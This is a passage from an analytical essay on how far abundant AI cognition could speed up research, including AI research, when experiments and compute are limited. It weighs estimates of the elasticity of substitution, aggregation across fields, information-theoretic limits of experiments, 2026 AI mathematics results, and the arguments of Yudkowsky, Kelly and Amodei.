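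Growiec and Muck also tested whether σ is constant in ordinary production, using data on American businesses from 1948 to 2013. They rejected the CES function, which assumes a constant σ, in favour of each of six alternatives, but the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Capital per worker, adjusted for workers' rising productivity, varied by no more than about 40 percent over the period, which is too little to distinguish the alternatives clearly.

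In their more reliable estimates, σ is higher when capital is plentiful relative to labour. If we take those functions literally, output has no ceiling when capital grows without limit and labour stays fixed, but it has a low ceiling when labour grows and capital stays fixed. It is hard to say which case AI research would resemble, because thinking has always been labour and AI will supply it with machines, which count as capital. The estimates concern factories and offices, not research, but they show that we can't assume even the direction in which σ changes.

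### Short-run and long-run substitution

A more specific reason to expect σ to rise is that people invent methods to suit the inputs they have. When the inputs change, the old methods therefore work badly until someone invents new ones.

Charles Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, used this idea to reconcile two facts about the American economy. Between 1960 and 1996, capital's share of income rose from 13 to 46 percent in the leather industry and fell from 41 to 22 percent in motor vehicles, whereas a Cobb-Douglas function would keep these shares constant. Yet the economy had grown steadily while equipment kept getting cheaper, which in standard models requires a Cobb-Douglas function. Jones proposed that σ is below one in the short run and equal to one in the long run.

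In the model, each production technique suits one ratio of machines to workers. With a given technique, extra machines add nothing (σ = 0). Researchers discover techniques at random, and each technique has two numbers that describe how productive it makes workers and machines. Jones draws both numbers from Pareto distributions, in which very good draws are rare but there is no upper limit. The economy then uses the best technique for the machines and workers it has. As the number of known techniques grows, output from the best available technique approaches

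y ∝ k^(β/(α+β))

where k is capital per worker, and α and β describe how rare good draws are for workers and for machines. (This α isn't the weight in the CES function.) The result is a Cobb-Douglas function, even though no single technique allows any substitution. In a simulation with 300 techniques, the exponent came out at 0.336, close to the predicted one third.

The long-run σ of exactly one depends on the Pareto assumption and on the two numbers being independent. If they tend to go together, the long-run σ can differ from one and may exceed it. Jones, in *The Shape of Production Function and the Direction of Technical Change*, gives one reason to take the Pareto assumption seriously, since models where people search for ideas need it to produce steady growth. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2015), in *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share*, reach a similar split between short and long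 run by assuming that changing technology is costly.

Direct estimates are less encouraging. The review by Knoblach and colleagues put the long-run σ for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. That might mean the period those studies treat as the long run was too short for new methods to appear, or that the economy never fully reaches the long run Jones describes.

If the account holds for research, a thousand times as much thinking raises research effort 4.5-fold with the old methods and 32-fold once methods have adapted, assuming equal weights and a short-run σ of 0.7. Forethought argues that fast AI could adapt the methods in days or weeks instead of years or decades.

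How much this matters depends on how far methods lag. Suppose the amount of thinking doubles every six months. If methods are always a year out of date, there is four times as much thinking as they were designed for, and research effort is about 90 percent of what it would be with up-to-date methods. If they are always five years out of date, it is only 14 percent. Research effort has no ceiling in either case, because the methods keep improving.

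Forethought's argument is strongest where changing the method means rewriting software. A laboratory that wants to replace a bench test with a calculation has to check the calculation against bench results, and may need instruments that don't exist yet. Jones's model leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that new techniques arrive at a fixed rate and that discovering them uses no resources. If discovering methods takes experiments, a shortage of experiments will also slow the move to methods that need fewer of them.

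### Are the ceilings too low to believe?

Forethought also judges estimates of σ by the speed limits they imply. It reports that estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, these imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers could make AI software progress only 2 to 100 times as fast on today's chips. Forethought finds a limit below 10 implausible, which would rule out any σ below 0.77. It also doubts, less strongly, that the limit is below 30, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. If the limit is at least 30, nearly all of the estimates from the wider economy are too low for AI research.

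The case rests on the claim that unlimited researchers with fixed compute could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, make every piece of software more efficient and come up with much better ideas to test. Forethought notes that a washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

Suppose abundant thinking let a company learn as much from experiments a third of the size, avoid half the remaining computation by stopping bad runs early, and choose ideas that are twice as likely to work. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to a twelvefold gain. But they probably overlap, since a company that chooses better ideas has fewer bad runs to stop. A company could measure each factor, but until one does, the figure of 10 is a judgement about a situation no one has seen. Forethought grants that a sceptic could accept a low limit. The chip time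 saved in *TasteVal* doesn't settle the matter either, because even the best current model provides far less than unlimited thinking.

The argument also assumes equal weights. If the weight on compute is 0.3, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to a σ of 0.66 instead of 0.77. Someone sure that the ceiling exceeds 10 could therefore keep a σ of 0.7 and conclude that compute has a smaller weight.

Under a CES function with σ at 0.7 and equal weights, an AI company with the usual chips but staff who think ten times as slowly would progress 4.2 times as slowly as a normal company, while one with staff who think ten times as fast would progress only 2.4 times as fast. This difference answers a thought experiment that seems to help the optimists. In that argument, the slow company would surely make much slower progress, so it would be an odd coincidence if thinking ten times faster than today's researchers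 made little difference. The sceptic can explain the difference by claiming only that both inputs are valuable today, and companies' willingness to pay for both supports that claim.

For a thousandfold increase in thinking, the formula gives a speed-up of 10-fold to 32-fold across Forethought's preferred range for σ, 0.83 to one. Forethought nonetheless describes the difference between the two ends as small until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold.

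### What the growth of computing since 2012 can test

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a historical check. In the 13 years after 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet set off the current boom in neural networks, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude. Research labour grew by only three or four, and by less after allowing for duplicated effort. If σ were well below one, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute.

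If researchers and compute each took half of spending in 2012 and σ is 0.7, a 30,000-fold rise in compute per researcher should have cut compute's share to about 1 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only around a third of the cost of training models. For a σ of 0.7 to produce that split, compute would have needed more than 99 percent of spending in 2012. But AlexNet, built that year, ran on two gaming graphics cards, which cost far less than the time of the people who wrote it.

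This is strong evidence against a constant σ of 0.7 between researchers and raw compute. It also bears directly on a large increase in thinking, because AI would run the history backwards. Multiplying today's thinking by 30,000 with fixed compute would restore the ratio of 2012, when extra researchers were clearly still worth hiring. If thinking's share of spending stays at a third or more all the way back, research effort rises by at least

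30,000^(1/3) ≈ 31

The calculation assumes that spending shares reflect the value of each input and that the research production function has kept its shape since 2012. The second assumption is doubtful if research now depends on near-frontier experiments.

In that case, the check is much weaker. Suppose the number of such experiments stayed constant while effective research labour grew tenfold. With σ at 0.7, the share of spending on experiments would rise from 50 to 73 percent, which fits the estimate for salaries quite well. A thousandfold increase in thinking would then take the ratio of inputs far outside its past range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* somewhat supports this version, since it also suggests that much past progress brought gains mainly at large scale.

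Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate requires much less extrapolation than most, because the ratio of compute to workers varied enormously in their data, but it has the same weakness. Greenblatt's check therefore narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it. Someone who believes there is a low ceiling on speeding up AI research has to defend the claim that experiments must get larger as frontier models do.

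### Doing the computation by hand

Forethought credits Greenblatt with another argument, about the limit itself. An AI experiment is a long series of arithmetic operations. Enough researchers could do that arithmetic in their heads and get the result without any experimental compute. Thinking can therefore replace experiments completely in principle, so no fixed limit can be exactly right.

The logic is sound for AI research, but the numbers make it irrelevant, as Forethought acknowledges. A modern AI chip can finish an experiment of 10¹⁸ operations in under an hour, while a billion minds each doing one operation a minute would need about 1,900 years. AI minds also run on chips, and thinking through a multiplication takes vastly more computation than doing it directly. A company with enough chips to run those minds would do better to run the experiment on the chips.

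So the argument shows that σ must rise at some extreme ratio of thinking to compute, but that ratio may lie outside the range that forecasts cover.

In laboratory science, the argument fails even in principle for some questions. A simulation can only produce the consequences of what people put into it. Chemists can calculate many properties of a molecule because they know the relevant physical laws and which atoms it contains. But before anyone sequenced the virus that causes Covid, no amount of thinking could have shown which of the possible genomes was spreading in Wuhan. Someone had to take a sample. That sample was small and quick to sequence, though, so needing an observation doesn't by itself imply a low limit on the pace of research.

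### What an estimate can still rule out

If each extra unit of thinking adds less to research effort than the one before, an estimate from small changes still sets an upper limit on the effect of a large one, because research effort can't rise above a straight line that continues its current slope. For example, if thinking has half the weight today, ten times as much thinking can raise research effort at most 5.5-fold (0.5 + 0.5 × 10), even if σ changes along the way.

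Knowing σ over a limited range tightens this bound. Suppose we know that σ is 0.7 until thinking reaches 1.41 times its current level, and nothing about what happens beyond that. The possible effects are then:

| Increase in thinking | Lowest possible research effort | Highest possible research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 times | 1.2 | 390 |

A good local estimate can thus refute both the claim that ten times as much thinking would make research ten times as fast and the claim that laboratories are already so short of experiments that extra thinking is worthless. It can't establish a ceiling of 5 or show that there is no ceiling. Even the upper bounds could fail if thinking has increasing returns, as Trammell suggests it might in a single very large AI system.

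Cunningham and colleagues think it is "not obvious" what the research production function looks like, partly because people understand so little about how AI systems differ from human researchers. But they need only the elasticity at a given moment to tell whether AI progress is reinforcing itself then, and they propose measuring it repeatedly as AI improves. They warn that the elasticities may change, so an acceleration could begin and then run into a bottleneck.

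Experiments could also widen the observed range. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. A trial that doubled a team's labour would do little to distinguish between the three curves above. If a trial with teams of AI agents, like the extension of *TasteVal* suggested earlier, went up to 1,000 agents, it would show the effect of a thousandfold increase directly, at least for research that fits within a small compute budget.

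## Do bottlenecks in single projects bind research as a whole?

A biologist who runs out of bench time can't easily become a mathematician, but if thinking gets cheap, funders can move money from biology to mathematics, and within biology to projects that need few experiments. Research as a whole would then use more thinking per experiment even if no single project did, so σ can be higher for research as a whole than for any single project.

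### How moving between fields raises σ

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, worked out the size of this effect for factories that use capital and labour. If every factory has the same σ, the figure for all of them together is

σ(aggregate) = (1−χ)σ + χε

The term with σ covers substitution inside each factory. The term with ε covers customers, who buy more from the factories whose prices have fallen. ε is customers' elasticity of substitution between the products of different factories. χ measures how much the factories differ in their mix of inputs:

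χ = Σ θᵢ(αᵢ − α)² / [α(1−α)]

The same approach applies to research, with fields in place of factories. αᵢ is the share of field i's spending that goes to experimental inputs, α is the average share, and θᵢ is field i's share of all research spending. If every field needs experiments to the same extent, χ is zero and moving money between fields achieves nothing. If some fields are pure thought and the rest are pure experiment, χ is one and only ε matters.

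Suppose there are two equally large fields, a theoretical one that spends 10 percent of its money on experiments and a laboratory one that spends 60 percent. The average is 35 percent, and each field is 25 points away from it, so

χ = 0.25² / (0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 0.275

Suppose σ is one half in both fields and ε is 2. When thinking becomes one percent cheaper, costs fall by 0.9 percent in the theoretical field and by 0.4 percent in the laboratory field. Theoretical results become 0.5 percent cheaper relative to laboratory results, so funders raise the ratio of theoretical to laboratory results they buy by about one percent. The aggregate σ is 0.725 × 0.5 + 0.275 × 2, or about 0.91. It exceeds one only if ε is above about 2.3. If ε is below one half, the aggregate σ is lower than σ in either field.

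### What happened in factories

Oberfield and Raval used census data on more than 180,000 American plants. Wages vary across the country, while machines cost roughly the same everywhere, so they could compare plants in high-wage and low-wage areas in the same year. They therefore didn't have to guess how productivity changed over time, and that guess is the main weakness of the national estimates for research.

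"Micro Data and Macro Technology" estimates that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is between 0.3 and 0.5 for a single plant and between 0.5 and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Customers switching between plants accounted for about a third of all substitution. The effect was modest because plants are fairly alike in how much capital they use relative to labor. χ, which measures these differences, averaged only 0.1 within industries and was 0.07 between them. In 1987, the elasticity of demand, ε, was 3 to 7 for plants in the same industry, but materials made up about half of a typical plant's costs, which reduced the effective elasticity to 2.9. Weighting the plant-level σ of 0.43 by 1 − χ and the 2.9 by χ gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68, for the average industry.

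Research fields probably differ much more than factories do, so moving between fields could matter more. To find χ for research, somebody would have to measure what each field spends on experiments.

In principle the effect can be very large. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that plants with fixed proportions (σ = 0) can add up to a Cobb-Douglas economy (σ = 1). But his result requires the differences between plants to follow a particular Pareto distribution, much like the one Charles Jones assumed for techniques. So Oberfield and Raval measured the differences directly. In their model of inventors who respond to prices, new inventions move the aggregate σ from below one towards one but never past it.

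Oberfield and Raval (2014), a draft of the same paper, estimated the aggregate elasticity at about 0.7, and Epoch AI used that figure to argue that compute would limit AI research. But the aggregate figure includes the effect of customers switching between plants. For one AI company with one way of improving its models, the plant-level elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 would be a closer match, if evidence from factories applies at all. With equal weights on the two inputs, using the plant-level figure lowers the maximum speedup from 5 times to between 1.3 and 2 times.

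### The ceiling after a large change

In the two-field example, unlimited thinking could raise the pace of research to at most 18 times today's. An aggregate σ of 0.91 makes it look as if there is almost no bottleneck. If σ stayed at 0.91 as thinking grew without limit, the ceiling would be tens of thousands of times today's pace.

The difference arises because the formula holds only for small changes. With σ at one half, experiments take a growing share of spending in both fields as thinking gets cheaper, until they account for close to 100 percent in each. The fields then no longer differ in their mix of inputs, so χ falls to zero and the aggregate σ falls back to one half.

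The table shows the result when thinking is unlimited and the total stock of equipment is fixed but can move freely between the two fields. Speeds are multiples of today's.

| ε | Aggregate σ today | Ceiling for both fields combined | Theoretical field | Laboratory field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 5.8 | 35 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 18 | 68 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 29 | 70 | almost 0 |

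With ε at 2, about 97 percent of the equipment ends up in the theoretical field, and laboratory research nearly stops. Funders who accepted that shift would count it as an 18-fold acceleration. If the equipment can't move, perhaps because astronomers can't use a mouse facility, research can speed up at most 5-fold.

An aggregate σ well above one today therefore doesn't remove the ceiling. The ceiling disappears only if at least one field has no ceiling of its own and ε is at least one, so that progress in that field can make up for slow progress elsewhere.

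### Many routes to one goal

Both conditions are easier to meet when the "fields" are different methods of reaching the same goal. Someone who wants a better AI model doesn't care which method produced it, so ε between methods may be extremely high.

Forethought uses this to argue against compute bottlenecks in AI research. It describes the CES function with σ below one as a "weakest link" formula and proposes a "strongest link" view instead. Developers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better software around existing models, or have models produce the data that train their successors. Each route has its own σ, and developers will use whichever route has the most favourable σ.

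Suppose, for example, that 99 percent of today's progress comes from a route with a σ of one half and equal weights, and the other 1 percent comes from a Cobb-Douglas route in which thinking has a weight of 0.7. If each route gets a thousand times as much thinking and no more compute, the main route only doubles its pace. The minor route goes 126 times as fast and alone produces more than all of today's progress. With a million times as much thinking, the minor route supplies nearly all progress. An estimate of σ from today's data would hardly reflect the minor route, because it is such a small part of current research.

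The argument's weak point is that such a route may not exist. Forethought's list contains plausible candidates, but nobody has shown that any of them lacks a ceiling. A route may also be minor today because its gains soon run out. Better software around a model, for example, can only get so much out of that model. And the routes may share a final step. If a company has to confirm every promising idea in a large training run, ideas from all four routes have to wait for the same chips. Drug developers have a similar problem, since a molecule has to go through trials in patients whether it came from theory or from screening.

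### When one result cannot replace another

ε is probably much lower between research goals than within one. Theorems can't substitute for a pancreatic cancer treatment, however easy they become to prove. Factories show the same pattern, with an ε of 3 to 7 between plants in one industry but only about 1 between industries.

Suppose mathematics makes up 1 percent of the value of research, and AI makes it a thousand times as fast while nothing else changes. The combined value of research rises by 1 percent if ε is one half, by 7 percent if ε is one, and by 71 percent if ε is 2. Benjamin Jones's double bottleneck, in which slow fields hold back the economy, depends on ε being low. Fields can partly substitute for one another, because people often want something broader than a particular drug, such as a longer life, and several fields can contribute to that. But most of the other ways to lengthen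 life also need long trials.

Even when users would accept a different result, researchers have to be willing to produce it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health offered money for work on chosen topics, and concluded that "the switching costs of science are large". The American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that scientists cared far more about whether a topic resembled their earlier work than about the money. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a fairly small change of direction took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The targeted grants may still have been worth it, because they seem to have attracted more productive scientists.

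AI should make switching fields much easier. A model that is already competent in both fields can switch in seconds and has no reputation to protect in the old one. The evidence on people is therefore a poor guide to how quickly abundant AI cognition would switch fields. But the cost of moving equipment stays about the same.

### Mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics needs almost no experiments, so it is the obvious place to look for progress that isn't limited by laboratory work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a series of AI results in the field within six months. In May, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of further results. On November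 20, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

The October release gives the best idea of the cost. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each of the 372 problems cost between $1,000 and $11,000, counting the failures. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt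 to a single AI agent, so they didn't depend on coordinating a large team either.

This is very strong evidence that abundant AI thinking can transform a field where thinking is nearly the only input. It provides no evidence about σ in a laboratory, because there was no shortage of experiments for the thinking to make up for. The model also made no progress on about nine tenths of the problems, so even a field without experiments currently has limits.

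The formula predicts that research effort will move towards mathematics. AI companies have certainly assigned people and chips to it, but at three hours each, the 372 successes took only about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, so output jumped without much effort moving. The companies also have another reason to choose mathematics: computers can check proofs, which makes the field a convenient test of new models. OpenAI gives evaluating its models as one purpose of the work. Universities and governments moving money from laboratories to theory would be better evidence of a shift, but a company's release of proofs can't show whether that has happened.

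The benefits for experimental fields are also unclear so far. The October release included, as one of its most striking results, the first proof that a whole strip of the plane contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Leech and colleagues rate its practicality as "none" because the algorithms it improves already have fast alternatives. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, Neuroskeptic (2026) asks what the later proof means for a neuroscientist who works with "evidence, experiments, and data".

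Mathematics sometimes reduces the number of measurements an experiment needs. In the mid-2000s, mathematicians showed how to reconstruct certain images from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary, and MRI scanners now use the method to shorten scans. Such a theorem lets a hospital do more scans with the same machine, so it helps an experimental field directly, whatever the value of ε. A few of several hundred new results may have similar uses, but finding out which could take years.

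Somebody also has to understand a result before using it. Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proof-checking programs confirmed it within a day. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version is 60,000 pages long and that many mathematicians doubt how useful such proofs are if nobody can follow them. Readers' attention has become a scarce input, at least for now. AI can probably relieve this shortage, since shortening and explaining a proof is itself cognitive labour. OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding AI's results.

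The skill behind the proofs could matter more to laboratories than the proofs themselves. Williams suggests that this skill resembles the mathematical skill needed to improve AI models, so AI research might benefit soon. But Williams also says it may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, in which case a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be mediocre at choosing the next experiment.

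## Can greater intelligence stand in for experimental data?

The estimates of σ for research all compare larger numbers of researchers with smaller ones. But AI may also supply better researchers. Given 100 bench hours a week, five brilliant chemists might discover more than fifty average ones. Forethought argues that economic estimates miss much of what happens when AI improves itself, because they don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster, and it sees this as a reason to expect a higher σ in AI research. But greater intelligence could instead change another part of the formula, which would affect the speed ceiling very differently.

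### Three places in the formula

Intelligence could act as extra labour, make each experiment more productive, or change σ itself. To cover all of these, the CES function needs two more letters:

Y = [α(qE)^ρ + (1−α)(sL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s is the number of today's researchers whose work one smarter researcher can do. The letter q is the number of today's experiments that one better-chosen or better-analysed experiment is worth. When σ is below one and thinking grows without limit, research effort approaches

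q · α^(1/ρ) · E

The ceiling does not depend on s, so if a genius is only equivalent to a crowd of ordinary researchers, greater intelligence does not raise it. Better experiments raise the ceiling in proportion to q. Changing σ changes ρ, which can move the ceiling a long way or remove it. The table assumes equal weights, fixed experimental inputs and, except in the last row, a σ of 0.7.

| What greater intelligence does | Pace with ten times as many researchers | Ceiling |
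|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 5 |
| Each researcher does the work of ten | 3.7 | 5 |
| Each experiment is worth ten | 10 | 50 |
| σ rises to 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |

Faster thinking counts as extra labour, and in Benjamin Jones's model so does greater intelligence. A better machine in that model only does more of its own tasks, so a small percentage improvement speeds up progress by just that percentage multiplied by the machines' share of spending.

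Fifty ordinary chemists also choose experiments better than five do, and any estimate of σ already includes that gain. To avoid counting it twice, q should cover only the improvements that no number of ordinary chemists would make. For example, they might check each other's designs thoroughly and all miss the idea that makes half the designs unnecessary.

Greater intelligence would change σ if it led to a new way of replacing experiments with thinking. An accurate theory of how drugs bind to proteins, for example, would let a laboratory calculate as many binding results as it liked instead of measuring them. At first this might look like a rise in q, since the laboratory would get more results per experiment either way. But if the laboratory then added still more thinking, its research would keep speeding up only if σ had changed.

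### How much can better choices gain?

If one experiment in ten now succeeds, a researcher who always picked the successful one would get ten times as many successes from the same bench. Selection can't do better than that. In a field where half of all experiments succeed, the limit is a factor of two. (This treats failures as worthless, which is a little unfair to them, because they rule things out.)

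Larger gains are possible only if better hypotheses also make each success worth more. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times as good as the best people at selecting AI experiments. If one in ten experiments succeeds today, choosing only successful ones gives a tenfold gain, so each success would also have to be worth 100 times as much as today's. Some discoveries are worth that much, and the transformer was probably worth far more than 100 typical improvements to a language model. But there may be few such discoveries to make at any one time, and once an AI has made them, the next best ideas are worth less.

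Kokotajlo and Lifland also use experiment selection to answer the objection from Amdahl's law. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, Amdahl's formula limits the overall speed-up to a factor of two. But if the experiments become ten times as valuable, progress can be far more than twice as fast even though each experiment takes as long as before. This is right if the better experiments require no more resources than the ones they replace. In the CES formula, the full tenfold gain also requires enough thinking to keep up with the richer results, but this section is about the case where thinking is abundant.

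### How much can one experiment tell?

Information theory sets a different kind of limit. An experiment with k possible outcomes yields at most log₂ k bits of information, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. A yes-or-no test therefore yields at most one bit, or about half a bit if it gives the wrong answer 11 percent of the time.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds is toxic. A laboratory that tests them one at a time needs about 500 tests on average. A cleverer laboratory can find it in ten tests by mixing half of the compounds together, testing the mixture, and then repeatedly halving whichever group contains the toxic one. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities, so no cleverer method can reliably find the compound in nine tests.

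There are two ways past that limit, and both depend on observations. If chemists already know enough to narrow the candidates to eight, three tests are enough, but that knowledge came from earlier experiments. The laboratory can also use a better instrument, since one with 1,000 possible readings could in principle identify the compound in a single run. Sequencing the genome of the Covid virus was informative for the same reason. Each of the genome's roughly 30,000 letters has four possible values, so one sequence can hold up to 60,000 bits.

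When the data are silent about something, thinking doesn't help at all. If F is the unknown fact, D is the data and g(D) is any conclusion that someone draws from the data, then

I(F; g(D)) ≤ I(F; D)

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If the data reveal nothing about F, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the left, however brilliant g may be.

Perfect selection, such as always picking the one experiment in ten that will succeed, requires log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information per choice. A researcher who can do this already has the answer in existing data, and running the experiment only confirms it. Whether greater intelligence can replace experiments therefore depends largely on how many unnoticed answers the existing data contain.

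### Yudkowsky's case that people waste data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thinks an enormous number of conclusions can be drawn from a small amount of data. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received one picture of about 4.2 million bits, which they study for ten years until the next one arrives. By the third picture, they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions of space.

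Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of using data efficiently. He accepts that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but argues that this limit is far higher than people tend to assume, because they expect it to lie near what they are used to.

The story also shows a limit of thinking without new data. After a civilisation of geniuses has worked for ten years, two theories of the first picture remain. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to reject one of them.

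*Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) makes the argument with numbers. Picking the right theory out of 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits of evidence. With only 20 bits, about 100 theories would pass every test. Yudkowsky reasons that Einstein must therefore already have had enough evidence to single out the equations of general relativity when he first wrote them down. It would also be an odd coincidence if he had just enough evidence to notice the theory but not to be confident in it. Einstein therefore had good reason to be sure before anyone measured starlight bending during the eclipse of 1919.

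Commenters on the post object that Einstein may have been lucky. Many physicists had a favourite branch of mathematics, and one of them was bound to pick the right one. Luck of this sort can explain only part of the 27 bits, though. If 100 physicists each guessed a different theory, their guesses together would cover for about 7 bits, and the other 20 would still have to come from evidence. (The 100 million is an invented figure, so the split is only illustrative.)

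Tom Zahavy, an AI researcher, draws a different lesson from the same episode. He argues, The Decoder reports, that Einstein faced no crisis in the data, because experiments had confirmed Newton's physics with great precision. AI models learn by correcting errors, and would have had almost none to correct here. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it would have arrived at those assumptions. Newton's physics did have one known error, a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. But if Zahavy is right about the rest, physics in 1915 was short of ideas, not measurements, which helps Yudkowsky's case about what very good thinking could do.

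Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, as one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's. The blogger titotal investigated this claim in a post. By the third frame of an ordinary webcam, the apple has fallen about two centimetres, and over that distance the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by far less than the width of a proton, so the pictures can't favour Einstein. Nearly all of the megabytes in the pictures describe the apple and the lighting, so it doesn't help that the equations would fit in a kilobyte. Yudkowsky could be right that a superintelligence would think of the theory, but it would still need a telescope to confirm it.

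Gravity is also a favourable example because its laws are short. The human genome, by contrast, has about three billion letters, many of them accidents of evolution that nobody could derive from principles. The more of a subject consists of such accidents, the more of it researchers have to observe directly.

### Kelly's case that the data are missing

In the essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, Kelly argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. He also argues that physicists 1,000 times as smart as today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Kelly repeated the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, also on The Technium, adding that experiments often yield contradictory data, which then require more experiments.

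Kelly is probably right about particles that no collider has yet had the energy to produce, because the existing data may contain no information about them. But "nothing new" goes too far, since old collider data could still contain patterns that nobody has noticed. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much can be learned from old results. It predicts in minutes or hours shapes that could take a laboratory months or years to measure, but it learned to do this from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. Kelly could fairly say that the experiments came first, and Yudkowsky could fairly say that people had looked at those shapes for decades without learning to predict new ones nearly as well.

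Kelly also asks for evidence that human intelligence isn't already close to the maximum. Chess provides some, since the best programs play far better than any person. Whether people are close to the maximum at choosing experiments is still an open question. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the best AI researchers are so far ahead of good ones that it would be strange if the best person alive were exactly at the limit. It is reasonable to guess from this that somewhat better researchers are possible, but the argument gives little idea of how much better they could be.

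### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei accepts most of Kelly's obstacles and still expects very fast progress. He lists five things that limit intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people such as laws and ethics, and the laws of physics. Chaotic systems show how complexity limits prediction. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times as precisely makes the forecast useful for only ten more days.

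Even so, Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that major discoveries of new tools, such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope, come roughly once a year and arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. Amodei thinks more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. A few people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on lengthy searching. Many could also have been made years earlier.

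The tools matter here because they increase what each experiment can reveal, so this is mainly a forecast about q. With a σ of 0.7 and equal weights, extra labour alone could make biology at most five times as fast, so it could never produce a tenfold speedup. If each experiment became worth at least two of today's, the ceiling would rise to at least 10. Building more laboratories would raise it in the same way.

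Amodei's evidence for the role of skill is unclear because scientists who make one great discovery usually get larger laboratories, which help them make the next. CRISPR is also mixed evidence. Biologists first reported the strange repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, without knowing their purpose. In 2005, several groups compared the stretches between the repeats with databases of known DNA and found matches to viruses, which suggested an immune system. That step took only thinking and existing data, though the viruses had to be in the databases already. Other researchers then needed experiments on live bacteria to show that the immune system worked, and more experiments to turn it into a tool. Better thinkers could surely have shortened the 25 years between the first report and the tool, but the experiments would still have taken time.

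Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years in ten. The average pace is the same, but a project needs a certain number of rounds of experiments, and each round takes time. One year may be too short for any project to finish, while over ten years many projects can go through their rounds in parallel.

Amodei adds that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so better thinking can directly reduce the need for experiments by finding stronger drugs. A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the drug's effect in standard deviations. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with an effect of 0.8 needs 25. Safety testing is harder to speed up. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients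 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, however well the drug works.

### What eight AI researchers said

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people than if everyone were as good as the median. Eight people answered, and the median answer was 6.25 times. Better selection of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 overall.

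Eight friends are a tiny sample, and none of them has worked at a company where everyone is as good as the best person. The comparison also starts from a company made up only of median researchers, and no real company is like that. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that replacing today's actual staff with researchers as good as the best would speed up research by about 2.5 times.

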